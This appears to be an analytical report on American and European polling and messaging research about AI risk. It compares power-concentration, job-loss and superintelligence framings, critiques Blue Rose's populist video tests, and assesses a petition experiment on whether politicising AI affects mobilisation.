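The survey in Travis M.'s *Study Report* covered 403 people in the United States, recruited through the online platform Positly. Respondents saw 16 concerns about AI, one at a time and in random order, and rated each from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). A random 200 read only a one-sentence definition of each concern, while the other 203 also read a longer description with examples.

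Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams, authoritarian control and job losses. The table shows where concerns about power and about AI's own capabilities ranked. The mean ratings come from a reader's comment on *What concerns people about AI*, the LessWrong forum post that announced the study. The comment gives exact scores for some concerns and a range for others.

| Concern | Place out of 16 | Mean rating | What the short definition described |
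|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian control | 3rd | 3.05 | Regimes or other powerful entities use AI for mass surveillance and suppression |
| Concentration of power | 5th | 2.74 | A few people, companies or governments monopolise advanced AI and gain control over society |
| Ceding control to AI | 7th | 2.5 to 2.7 | AI systems run more and more of society, and humans lose control over the future |
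| Inequality | 11th | 2.5 to 2.7 | The gains from AI go mostly to the wealthy and influential |
| Superintelligence | 13th | 2.24 to 2.7 | A hypothetical AI far beyond human ability gains the power to shape civilisation, potentially harmfully |

Concentration of power ranked eight places above superintelligence, but their average ratings differed by at most half a point. Low-quality AI content, in fourteenth place, averaged 2.24, so superintelligence averaged at least that. A rating of 2 meant "somewhat concerned", and only the possible suffering of AI systems averaged below that. Respondents therefore took superintelligence seriously, although they rated most other concerns higher.

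With 403 respondents, each mean has a margin of error of roughly 0.12, assuming ratings vary about as much as usual on a five-point scale. The gap between authoritarian control and concentration of power is well outside that margin, but the gap between concentration of power and jobs (0.06) is within it, and the concerns in seventh to twelfth place all lie within 0.2 of one another. Travis M. therefore treats only the top three concerns as clearly separate from the bottom twelve.

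The order could also change with the measure. Travis M. ranks the concerns only by their mean ratings, which can hide how many people feel strongly. Suppose 74% of people rate one concern 3 and the rest rate it 2. Its mean is 2.74, yet nobody is extremely concerned. If 60% rate another concern 4 and the rest rate it 0, its mean is only 2.4, but far more people might volunteer to work on it. The share of extreme answers would be more useful to a campaign looking for volunteers, and superintelligence might rank higher or lower on that measure.

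The wording probably lowered the ratings for superintelligence. Its short definition called it a "hypothetical scenario" that was only "potentially" harmful and did not mention extinction, whereas the definition of authoritarian control had no such hedges. The longer description warned of "the end of all life on earth", but it also said that one person in control of a superintelligence might control the entire world, so half the sample rated a mixture of a capability frame and a power frame.

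Average concern was 0.14 points higher with the longer descriptions, not a statistically significant difference. Travis M. concludes that more detail does not meaningfully increase concern, but the groups were too small to support that conclusion firmly. On the same assumption about how ratings vary, the true effect could be anywhere from about zero to 0.3 points.

Abstract wording may also have reduced concern about ceding control to AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that, when asked about specific decisions, fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI decide on its own who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, wanted AI kept out altogether.

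Most people who worried about one danger in the Clearer Thinking study also worried about others. The average correlation between two concerns was 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about half the variation in the ratings. Power frames and capability frames are therefore unlikely to appeal to separate groups of people.

More conservative respondents were less concerned about inequality (a correlation of −0.22), but conservatism had no comparable link with concern about authoritarian control, concentration of power or superintelligence. This correlation explains only about 5% of the variation in concern about inequality, but it suggests that framing concentrated power as surveillance or monopoly could reach conservatives more easily than framing it as the rich getting richer. Messages about inequality also scored low in the eighteen-message test.

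The sample limits all these comparisons. Three-quarters of respondents said they had at least moderate knowledge of AI, and people who take online studies may be more familiar with it than the general public. The list also left out the effects of data centres on local communities, a concern about corporate power that people can see where they live.

### Harm by people or by machines

Quinnipiac University put a related choice directly to Americans in a larger poll from September 2026. It first asked how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Of those polled, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, which together make up the 73% reported in headlines. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

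The pollsters then asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Humans using AI worried more people, by 52% to 33%. Two percent volunteered that neither would harm humanity, and 12% gave no opinion. Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026) gives the sample as 1,202 people, so a 19-point lead is much too large to be chance. Humans using AI led even though the poll followed a run of warnings about rogue AI agents, which should have increased worry about the agents.

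The two results are compatible. Someone can fear for human survival because a government or terrorist might use AI to build a weapon, without expecting any AI system to act on its own. The 73% therefore includes people whose fears don't closely match a warning about AI escaping control.

The 52% may not all be worried about concentrated power, because "humans" could mean a scammer, a hostile army or a teenager making deepfakes as well as a billionaire. Scams and misinformation topped the Clearer Thinking list, so many people may have had crime in mind. A message about criminals misusing AI would call for different laws from a message about companies gaining too much power. It could even help the companies, which can present themselves as best placed to stop the criminals.

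Quinnipiac's question about company leaders comes closer to the power frame. Forty-five percent of Americans had no trust in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had little, and only 3% had a lot. A campaign that blames these leaders would start with an audience that already distrusts them. But people can distrust executives for exaggerating or cutting corners without believing that they will use AI to dominate everyone else.

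Support for regulation was so broad that neither frame could raise it much. In the same poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) adds that 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation, while 14% put innovation first. Any advantage of one frame over the other would therefore have to appear in how people act on these views.

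### Why people join a protest

The argument that framing AI risk as concentrated power will produce more action comes from research on protest in sociology, political science and social psychology. The sociologist William Gamson argued that people mobilise around a "collective action frame" with three parts: a sense of injustice, a belief that acting together can work, and a shared identity.

Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008), in *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action*, tested the three parts by combining results from 182 independent samples. They used these definitions:

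- Injustice is the perception or feeling that others treat one's group unfairly.
- Efficacy is the belief that the group can solve its problem through joint effort.
- Identity is how strongly a person identifies with the disadvantaged group or with a movement that represents it.

The outcome was collective action, measured as support for protest, intention to take part, or actual behaviour such as signing a petition. The table shows each motive's average correlation with action. By convention, 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

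| Measure or situation | Injustice | Efficacy | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Attitudes towards action | 0.45 | 0.70 (two samples only) | 0.49 |
| Intention to act | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Behaviour, including past behaviour people reported | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Response to a specific event or decision | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Response to a long-standing disadvantage | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

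Anger or resentment about unfair treatment correlated more strongly with action (0.49) than merely perceiving the treatment as unfair (0.34). Identifying with a movement (0.43) also predicted action better than identifying with the disadvantaged group (0.34). For example, a woman who considers herself a feminist is more likely to protest for women's rights than one who identifies only with women as a group.

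Identity also seems to strengthen the other two motives. In 27 samples that measured all three, van Zomeren and colleagues fitted a model in which identity affects action directly, and also indirectly by making people feel more wronged and more capable. The total effect of identity is the sum of the three routes:

0.21 + (0.26 × 0.28) + (0.19 × 0.28) ≈ 0.34

The first number is identity's direct effect on action. In each bracket, the first number is identity's effect on injustice or efficacy, and the second is that motive's effect on action. More than a third of identity's total effect is therefore indirect, through injustice and efficacy.

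A later and much larger synthesis, Agostini and van Zomeren's *Toward a comprehensive and potentially cross-cultural model* (2021), supports the main result. It combined 403 samples totaling 123,707 people and added a fourth motive, moral conviction. Each of the four had a medium-sized effect of its own. The strongest specific motives were anger at injustice, identification with a movement, and moral conviction.

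Framing AI risk as a problem of concentrated power provides several of these motives at once. A warning about billionaires enriching themselves at everyone else's expense identifies a wrong, someone to blame and a group that includes nearly every listener. *Social Identity, Perceived Emotional Synchrony, Creativity, Social Representations*, a study of Chile's 2019 protests, links these three motives to populist movements, in which ordinary people also oppose those in charge.

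The frame may also change how people understand a personal threat. According to van Zomeren and colleagues, people who see their group as worse off than another group are more likely to protest than people who see only themselves as worse off. This could explain why participants in focus groups run by Trippenbach and colleagues treated job loss as a reason to retrain. A power frame presents the same loss as "they are taking our jobs", which is a reason to organise.

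Moving people to act is harder with a capability frame. A machine that might outsmart everyone has not treated anybody unfairly, and if it really would outsmart everyone, resistance may seem pointless. But a speaker can fill these gaps by saying that companies are gambling with other people's lives without asking them. The capability frame may also produce stronger moral conviction, since few wrongs are as easy to condemn as knowingly risking everyone's death.

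### Applying the research to AI

None of this research compared messages about AI, so the case for power frames rests on an inference. One weakness is that people can worry about a danger without making it a priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought AI would likely drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues.

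A quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not rank AI as a top issue, while about 2% expected extinction and ranked it as one. Roughly one in 13 voters who expected extinction therefore ranked AI as a top issue, compared with about one in 18 other voters. Even believing that AI will probably end humanity was only weakly related to giving the issue priority. The poll has no similar figure for people worried about concentrated power, so it doesn't show that their worry has more political weight.

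The correlations in the protest research also imply that a single message has a small effect. Suppose a power frame makes people angrier by a fifth of a standard deviation, a respectable result for a short text. If the whole 0.21 correlation between injustice and behaviour is causal, the message raises the tendency to act by 0.2 × 0.21, or about 0.04 standard deviations. If 10% of people would sign a petition without the message, roughly 10.8% would sign with it. An experiment would need more than 20,000 people per group to detect that difference reliably.

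Even this estimate may be too high, because protesting may itself make people angrier and more united. Van Zomeren and colleagues found similar correlations whether or not a study allowed causal conclusions, which counts against this explanation. But Thomas, Zubielevitch and colleagues (2020) wrote that the literature lacked longitudinal tests of the model's causal assumptions, which would follow the same people over time.

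The research also studied causes other than AI. Van Zomeren and colleagues restricted their analysis to protest by members of disadvantaged groups, such as women, gay men, farmers or students facing higher fees. Many of these people shared an identity before any campaign began. "People whom AI might harm" is not yet a group that anyone feels part of, and it includes many who use AI every day.

However, such a group can form among people who may have had little in common before, such as residents who learn of plans for a nearby wind farm. *Collective action against corruption in Western and non-Western countries* describes a rival model in which moral outrage creates a new shared identity instead of depending on an existing one. If that model is right, a campaign against AI companies could build its own base of supporters.

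The kind of injustice in the message should matter too. Perceived injustice predicted action better when people faced a specific event or decision than when the disadvantage was long-standing (0.41 against 0.28), and the same was true of efficacy. Economic inequality is a long-standing disadvantage, so a message about a named company's decision to lay off 2,000 people, or to build a data centre beside a school, should mobilise people better than a general complaint about billionaires. Both messages are power frames, but we could learn little about one from an experiment that tested only the other.

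Power frames could also produce action that does nothing about advanced AI. Someone angry at rich technology companies might demand higher taxes, a break-up of monopolies or a ban on a local data centre. Breaking up a company could leave more firms racing to build the same systems. This concern applies especially to populist videos that present AI as one more part of a rigged economy.

A more specific power frame might avoid this problem. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on LessWrong, argues that AI would be dangerous even if it reliably did what its operators wanted, because it would replace the people the powerful now depend on. A government with automated workers and soldiers would need its citizens' cooperation less. In this version, the danger comes from what advanced AI can do as well as from who owns it, so higher taxes on technology companies would not be enough. To find out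 whether listeners draw that conclusion, researchers would have to ask them which laws they want after hearing the message, as well as whether they would sign something.

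## AI as part of a rigged economy: the Blue Rose tests

The case for blaming powerful people has so far rested on research about other causes. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a March 2026 slide deck from Blue Rose Research, adds experiments on AI itself. Blue Rose is a polling firm that works for Democrats, founded by the political consultant David Shor. It pooled survey experiments from January 2025 to March 2026 on more than 1,000 short videos in the style of social media posts and influencer clips. Videos in a category the firm calls "AI-Specific Populism" raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did.

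In the rest of the deck, Blue Rose argues that voters see rising prices and AI as a single threat, with AI as a new tool for the elite who already rig the economy. In December 2025, the firm asked 6,265 people to choose between two descriptions of the country. Sixty-four percent chose the one that began "Things in America are rigged for the elite", while 26% chose the one that said things were mostly fair and hard work paid off. Trump voters were almost evenly split, with 41% choosing "rigged" and 47% "fair".

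That question did not mention AI, and the firm asked its AI questions in later surveys. The deck therefore doesn't show whether the people who think the economy is rigged also worry about AI.

AI ranked only 29th in importance out of 39 issues, but it had risen more than any other over the past year. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* emphasised that AI had overtaken guns, climate change and abortion, but those three issues were all in the bottom ten.

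Naming AI also seems to make people more worried about their jobs. In March, 56% of respondents were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned about a job loss in that period from any cause. Every job lost to AI is also a lost job, so the second figure should be at least as high as the first. The survey had 6,594 respondents, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even if each question went to only half of them. A larger share, 79%, were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI-driven job losses.

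### A threat, a culprit and a remedy

Blue Rose included one transcript as an example of the videos that did well. The speaker opens by saying, "Within 5 years, AI is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs," then warns of mass unemployment and foreclosures. The speaker blames "mega-corporations" that would fire everyone and keep the profits, and the politicians who serve them, saying, "They work for the bots. We work for you."

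The remedy is an "American Stability Plan". Anyone who loses a job to AI gets a new one, with their income protected up to $250,000. Families get healthcare without premiums, and nobody who is willing to work loses their home. Corporations and billionaires who profit from AI pay for it all.

The script combines a present-harm frame with a power frame. The danger it describes is that AI will do exactly what its owners want, and that they want to stop paying people. It never suggests that AI might escape human control.

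Any of the three parts could explain the script's success. The remedy alone might be enough, because people like being promised a job and free healthcare. When Blue Rose asked how the government should protect people from AI job losses, 54% chose creating good-paying jobs and 17% chose giving people money directly. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* also reports that Americans prefer a jobs guarantee to a universal basic income. In The New Republic, Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collaborative urged Democrats to promise a federal job guarantee, arguing that most people want to earn their living through work.

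Shor has also credited the promises. He discussed the polling on Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* podcast. An unofficial summary of the episode, *David Shor and Byrne Hobart on the Politics of a White-Collar Wipeout* (2026), describes a similar package of income guarantees, job guarantees and protection from eviction. The package tested better than 98% of clips by Democratic professionals and polled at +30 overall and +15 among Trump voters. It may have been a different version, because the summary gives an income limit of $150,000, not $250,000. Another unofficial summary, Rosa Del Mar's *Political Salience And Public Opinion Dynamics* (2026), says messages about data centres moved opinion less than these guarantees did.

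If a clip scores higher than 98% of other clips, its score is probably partly due to luck. If the true effects of clips vary as much as the sampling errors in measuring them, a clip that scores four points above average has, on average, a true effect only two points above average. A second test on new respondents would give a fairer estimate.

Who a message blames may also matter, particularly for reaching Republicans. Blue Rose asked who should pay for a programme to protect workers from AI-driven job losses.

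| Preferred way to pay | All | Harris voters | Swing voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax the firms with the biggest AI profits | 49% | 47% | 48% | 50% |
| Tax the wealth of anyone who owns over $50 million | 27% | 33% | 26% | 20% |
| Not sure | 25% | 20% | 26% | 29% |

Trump voters were as willing as Harris voters to make AI companies pay, but less willing to tax the very rich in general. This fits the Clearer Thinking survey, in which conservatives were less concerned than others about inequality but no less concerned about concentrated power. The script blames both AI companies and billionaires, so it might do better with Trump voters if it left out the billionaires.

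Populist messages may also work for Democrats whatever the topic. The donor group Way to Win found a cumulative benefit from populist messages over conventional Democratic ones, according to NOTUS's *A Progressive Donor Group Wants Democrats to Go Hard at Economic Populism*. According to the podcast summary, however, Shor's most effective messages combined AI with populism and tested better than either issue alone. The summary gives no figures for the size of that advantage.

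An experimenter could test eight versions of the script, one for each combination of a large or small threat, a named culprit or none, and a promised remedy or none. Averaging across the versions would show what each part adds. Blue Rose's deck contains no such breakdown, so campaigners can't use it to decide which sentences to keep.

### What support for a party can show

Blue Rose measured support for Democrats in all these video tests. It did not report whether the videos made people more worried about advanced AI, more likely to support a law on it or more likely to call a legislator.

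Each dot on Blue Rose's chart shows one video's effect, and the firm grouped the dots by topic. Random assignment makes each dot a fair estimate for that video, but nobody randomly assigned topics to the people making the videos. If the best writers chose AI, or if AI videos made bigger claims, the AI category would score higher even if the topic itself made no difference. For example, the 75% claim implies that most of the audience could lose their jobs, and few scripts about prescription prices can make a claim that big.

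Party support also depends on what viewers think of the parties. A video about AI wins votes for Democrats only if viewers believe Democrats would handle AI better. Shor argued on the podcast that Republicans had put themselves in a weak position, because Trump had said AI would create many jobs and Vice President JD Vance had pledged never to regulate it. A video about extinction could frighten viewers far more than other videos and still leave their votes unchanged if they thought neither party would prevent extinction. By Blue Rose's measure that video would fail, even if its viewers were eager to sign a petition. The promise of free healthcare, on the other hand, could win over a viewer who doesn't care about AI.

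The advantage may not last. Voters have heard Democrats talk about healthcare for decades, so they learn little from another video on the subject, but a plan for AI job losses was new to most people in 2025. Some of that novelty will wear off as more candidates use the message. Hewitt and colleagues found in their archive of campaign ads that the features of successful ads in one election did not predict success in the next.

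The campaign strategist Anat Shenker-Osorio calls excessive reliance on issue polls and message trials "pollingism". According to Weekend Reading's *The problems with pollingism*, such tests are useful but can't show which messages will spread among distracted people. This is a serious limitation for influencer-style clips, which reach few people unless viewers share them.

Democratic groups are paying for more research. ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) reports that one of them, Tomorrow Together, announced in November a $1.1 million project on how to talk to voters about AI. The project is also meant to win votes. A group that wants limits on superintelligence would need to run the same videos with different questions at the end.

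### Was the public optimistic about AI?

Blue Rose's deck also shows how much answers to questions about AI depend on wording. One slide gives two very different figures for optimism and cites a single survey, of 8,559 people in January 2026.

| Question | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long-term impact of AI on society as a whole | 18% | 39% | 43%, including 29% "not sure" |
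| The future development of AI | 44% | 41% | 15% |

Pessimists outnumber optimists by more than two to one on the first question, but optimists are slightly ahead on the second. The share of pessimists is almost the same on both, so the difference comes mainly from people who were undecided on the first question and optimistic on the second.

Some of them may have understood the questions differently. A person can be optimistic that AI will keep improving without expecting society to benefit. The answer options may also matter, because the listed answers to the first question add up to only 86% and some respondents may have chosen a neutral option that the slide leaves out. In either case, many Americans had no settled view of AI, and a pollster's choice of question could make the country look hopeful or gloomy.

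### ITIF's criticism

In *Polling as Propaganda*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an industry-friendly think tank in Washington, attacked the deck as a Democratic messaging document presented as neutral research. Blue Rose does not appear to have replied publicly. The paper makes several accusations, some stronger than others.

**Leading questions.** Blue Rose asked whether the government should put more emphasis on helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limited tech companies' profits, or on incentives for innovation, even if companies profited "while eliminating jobs in the US". Respondents chose help for workers by 58% to 20%. ITIF objects that the question assumes workers can gain only if companies lose, and argues that new technology has generally raised living standards. The criticism is fair because both options take job losses for granted,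 and respondents could not choose innovation that creates jobs. The result shows that most respondents would side with workers if their interests conflicted with companies' profits, but the question did not test whether they expect such a conflict.

ITIF also accuses Blue Rose of priming respondents with talk of a rigged economy and then treating the 64% who agreed as confirmation. The deck gives little support for this accusation. Its language about technology being used to "stack the deck" is the firm's own commentary, and nothing in the deck suggests that respondents read it. However, the "rigged" question was crude, because someone who thought the economy was somewhat unfair had to choose between two extremes or say "not sure".

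The deck shows two results on the same slide: a nearly even split between optimists and pessimists, and the finding that 69% think AI would be mostly harmful if it became more intelligent than humans. The slide's heading begins with the statement that Americans "aren't wholly anti-AI". ITIF nevertheless accuses the deck of presenting figures selectively, by burying the even split and leading with the more alarming 69%, which ITIF dismisses as an answer to a science-fiction hypothetical. But the 69% is the more relevant number for studying attitudes to superintelligence, because AI companies are openly trying to build such systems.

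ITIF's most serious accusation is that the script makes a false claim about jobs. The speaker says AI "is projected" to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, but doesn't say who projected it. ITIF finds no credible basis for the figure and accuses Blue Rose of "optimizing disinformation".

Neither an alarming forecast from the industry nor a survey of economists comes close to supporting the 75%. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 essay, cites a prediction by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected about 6% unemployment in 2030, even with rapid AI progress. Unemployment figures don't measure how many jobs are eliminated, since people who lose one job can find another, but the gap is still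 large.

The false number also makes the experiments harder to interpret. If other AI videos made similar claims, their success may show only that voters respond to the threat of losing their jobs within five years. A campaign that kept to the evidence might have a smaller effect, but it would be less vulnerable to fact-checks, which online viewers may see but survey respondents do not.

### AI populism as a political current

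In the months around the deck's publication, commentators began describing "AI populism" as a movement of its own. The journalist Jasmine Sun defines it in *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) as a worldview that treats AI as "an elite political project to be resisted". In her account, AI populists object that out-of-touch billionaires are forcing a huge social change on people who never asked for it. They don't much care, she says, whether ChatGPT is useful to them or whether driverless taxis are safer.

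This complaint differs from the one that groups such as MIRI make. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) sorts the people trying to influence AI policy into six camps. The AI safety camp believes that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so the leading developers need binding rules. AI populists believe that the problem is who controls AI, rather than the technology itself. In an earlier version of the guide, Gage wrote that this camp thinks most people are open to the technology but reject the oligarchy and corruption that come with it. The camp treats job losses and surveillance both as real problems and as a way to recruit people to a broader fight over wealth and power.

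The coalition is broad. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (80,000 Hours, 2026) lists environmentalists who want to stop data centres, trade unions that fear job losses, social conservatives who dislike AI companions, and defenders of states' rights who oppose a federal ban on state AI laws. Despite their different goals, these groups can all oppose the same companies.

Other writers had noticed the same mood. Talking Points Memo's *AI, 'Populism' and the Centibillionaire Shangri-La* suggested that AI had come to symbolize a society in which tech lords make all the big decisions. The New York Times columnist David Wallace-Wells, quoted in *The populist backlash against A.I. is accelerating* (2026), wrote that many people now saw the biggest AI companies as "the new faces of American oligarchy".

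A Navigator Research poll seems to confirm this. Winsor (2026), in *'Smart Republicans Are Terrified'*, reports that 65% of voters agreed that AI executives were "part of a corrupt elite". But the full statement also included claims that the executives sell harmful, addictive products and use the money to manipulate politics. Someone who accepted only one of these claims might still have agreed with the statement, so 65% probably overstates support for each claim. Navigator also found that 62% of swing voters trusted neither party to manage the impact of AI, social media and large technology companies.

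*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argued in May that this mood was anxiety and not yet a backlash. AI was not among voters' top 20 issues, and pollsters consulted for the essay said its importance had probably stopped rising since January. The essay predicted a real backlash only if unemployment rose by at least two percentage points and the public blamed AI. By November, after midterm elections in which AI was a campaign issue, Shor was telling Democrats they were watching "the birth of a new political issue".

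Many people who blame the elite also fear the technology. The Mining Journal's *The rise of AI populism* (2026) describes a Washington conference in September where Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, attacked the corporate oligarchs behind AI. They demanded a stop to AI and warned of risks to jobs and even to the human species. Speakers like these connect the elite to the danger of AI because they think a few rich men are recklessly risking everyone's lives for profit.

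The same combination can also appeal to violent people. Sun reports that a man who threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written about existential risk and called AI executives psychopaths who were gambling with children's lives. She does not claim to know his motive or hold AI safety writing responsible. But a campaign that uses a power frame gives people someone to be angry at, so it also needs to give them something lawful to do.

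Populists and AI safety advocates are most likely to disagree over policy demands. Sun observes that politicians have used AI to justify policies they already wanted, such as Sanders's proposals for public healthcare and a tax on billionaires. For safety advocates, Blue Rose's American Stability Plan has the same weakness as these policies. It would make losing a job much less frightening, but a company could pay the plan's tax and keep building superintelligence.

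Sharing the profits could even increase support for faster development. In the survey Ramamurti describes, respondents asked who should own robots and AI systems most often said that every citizen should own an equal share. Equal ownership would address much of the populist complaint, but it would also give every citizen a financial reason to want AI companies to grow.

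## From opinion to signature: a petition experiment in three countries

Blue Rose asked viewers which party they supported. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) offered people a real petition. They surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy, showed most of them a short political speech about automation and AI, and invited everyone to sign the petition on Change.org.

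An optimistic speech and a balanced one lowered the share of people who said they would sign a petition, but a pessimistic one did not. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential".

### Three speeches and three petitions

The survey ran from October 10 to November 4, 2024, just before the US presidential election. After some questions about work, politics and technology, 3,304 randomly chosen respondents went straight to the policy questions. The others first read one of three speeches by an invented politician with no name or party.

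- In the optimistic speech (2,773 readers), AI raises productivity, creates jobs and frees workers from routine tasks. The politician promises to promote it.
- The pessimistic speech (2,650 readers) predicts fewer jobs, worse conditions and lower wages, with the benefits going to "tech tycoons". The politician promises to protect workers.
- In the balanced speech (2,691 readers), the future is uncertain and either outcome is possible. The politician promises to promote AI and protect workers.

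The pessimistic speech mainly uses a present-harm frame about jobs, but one sentence, about the tycoons, uses a power frame. The balanced speech also mentions the tycoons, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of that sentence.

Readers had to answer questions about their speech correctly before continuing. All respondents then said whether policymakers should intervene on automation and AI, gave reasons, and picked any policies they liked from a list of nine. Next, they could sign one of three petitions or none. One petition asked politicians to promote the technology, another to protect workers from it, and the third to do both. The researchers had added about 30 fake signatures to each petition to keep respondents from worrying about standing out.

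In the group that read no speech, 64% wanted policymakers to intervene and 45% said they would sign a petition (17% chose the pessimistic one, 16% the balanced one and 12% the optimistic one). The table shows how each speech changed the answers, in percentage points.

| Speech | Want intervention | Mention job losses as a reason | Would sign a petition | Would sign, US only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
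| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 | −5.1 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 | −5.1 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 (not significant) | +2.4 (not significant) |

The pessimistic speech had the largest effect on demand for government action, but it had no detectable effect on willingness to sign the petition. The balanced speech increased demand for government action but reduced willingness to sign. If the researchers had asked only the policy question, they would have concluded that the balanced speech helped people who want regulation.

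A general wish for intervention also did not turn into support for matching policies. Among the 10,877 respondents who passed an attention check, the pessimistic speech raised support for constraints on big technology companies by 2.5 points, and the optimistic speech, which did not criticise those companies, raised it by 2.4. Reading about AI and politics may have led people to tick more boxes. The exception was the tax on robots, which readers of the pessimistic speech supported clearly more than readers of the optimistic one did.

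### Did politicising AI reduce mobilisation?

The subtitle treats the three speeches as one thing, "politicising AI". Averaged over all their readers, the speeches lowered willingness to sign by about 1.9 points. But that average combines two falls with a small, uncertain rise, and it includes an optimistic speech that a campaigner warning about AI would not give.

The margin of error around the pessimistic speech's effect runs from a fall of 1.7 points to a rise of 3.3, so the experiment doesn't show that a pessimistic message has no effect on signing. The true effect could still be a rise of two or three points, which would be valuable to a campaign.

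Some of the fall after the other two speeches looks more like persuasion than apathy. The optimistic speech mainly reduced support for the pessimistic petition, by 2.3 points. Someone who now believes that AI will create jobs has less reason to demand protection from it. The balanced speech cut support for the optimistic petition by 3.4 points, presumably because it gave enthusiasts some doubts. In both cases, fewer people moved to another petition than left the first.

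Uneven dropout is another problem for the comparison with the group that read nothing. According to the study's registry entry, Battiston and colleagues' *Beliefs and attitudes on automation and AI* (2024), the survey software assigned respondents to the four groups in rotation, with 2,900 people planned for each. The groups that read a speech ended up about 18% smaller than the group that read nothing, because many people quit at the questions about the speech. The people who left tended to be younger, poorer and less educated. If they were also more willing to sign a petition, losing them would make the speech groups seem less willing to sign even if the speeches had no effect.

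The results held when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on age, gender, education, income and employment. Reweighting can't correct for carelessness, though, which may have affected the results. When the researchers kept only people who had made fewer than three mistakes on the questions, willingness to sign fell by 6.4 points after the optimistic speech, 6.5 after the balanced one and 1.6 after the pessimistic one. They took this to mean that their main estimates might be too low. But people who read no speech didn't answer these questions, so the filter removed only speech readers. It lowered all three estimates by a similar amount (2.4 to 3.4 points), as would happen if careless respondents tended to say yes.

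Comparing the speeches with each other avoids most of this difficulty, since their readers faced the same hurdle and did not differ significantly in background. Willingness to sign was 3.8 points higher after the pessimistic speech than after the optimistic one, and 4.3 points higher than after the balanced one. By a rough calculation, each gap is about three times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain either.

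The team had predicted the first of these gaps in their *Analysis Plan for "Beliefs and Attitudes on Automation and AI"*. They expected more mobilisation after the pessimistic speech than after the optimistic one, on the theory that people react more strongly to possible losses than to possible gains. They also expected readers of each speech to turn to the matching petition, but this did not happen.

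The falls were statistically significant only in the United States. They were smaller in Germany and Italy, between 1.4 and 3.0 points, but the differences between countries were not significant. It is therefore safer to treat the fall as one modest effect, estimated imprecisely in each country, than as specific to the United States.

People over 65 responded differently. The pessimistic speech raised their willingness to sign by 6.7 points and their support for the pessimistic petition by 7.7. The researchers examined a dozen subgroups, so some large numbers would appear by chance, but the second figure is about four times its standard error and would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The speech had a similar effect on people outside work, education and training, a group so large that it must include many pensioners. Jobs messages also scored highly with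 older people in the test of eighteen messages a year later. Two studies with different methods therefore suggest that warnings about work appeal to this age group, which also votes more than the young.

### From 43% to 3%

Across all four groups, almost 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition. Only 320 people (2.8% of the sample) did, or about one in fifteen of those who had said they would.

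The share of people who followed through also varied by petition. Of the 320 signatures, 52% went to the balanced petition, 36% to the pessimistic one and 12% to the optimistic one. The balanced and pessimistic petitions had been nearly tied when respondents only stated a choice. Judging from the choices in the group without a speech, people who picked the balanced petition were roughly three times as likely to sign as those who picked the optimistic one, perhaps because approving of progress isn't enough to make people sign.

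The order of the survey probably widened the gap. The researchers wanted to put the Change.org link directly after the question about signing, but the polling company did not allow it. Respondents first had to answer several more pages of questions about matters such as household income, religion and trust in institutions. The link appeared on the last screen, after they had finished the paid work. Signing also meant giving up the anonymity that the survey had guaranteed. The one-in-fifteen figure therefore reflects the inconvenience of signing as well as weak intentions.

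Climate surveys show a smaller gap. In *The attitude-behavior gap on climate action*, 51% of Americans said they would definitely or probably sign a petition about global warming, and 16% said they had signed one in the past 12 months, nearly one for every three who said they would. The figures come from six national surveys between 2021 and 2023, according to Ensia, an environmental magazine. But the climate signatures were self-reported and could be on any global warming petition from the past year. Battiston and colleagues used a harder test, counting signatures on three particular petitions.

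Making it easier to sign can produce far more signatures. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. The study included a signing form for real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament, animal welfare and child poverty. Participants chatted for about seven minutes with an AI model that either tried to persuade them to sign or, in the control group, discussed something neutral. Only a completed form with a name and email address counted as a signature. The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

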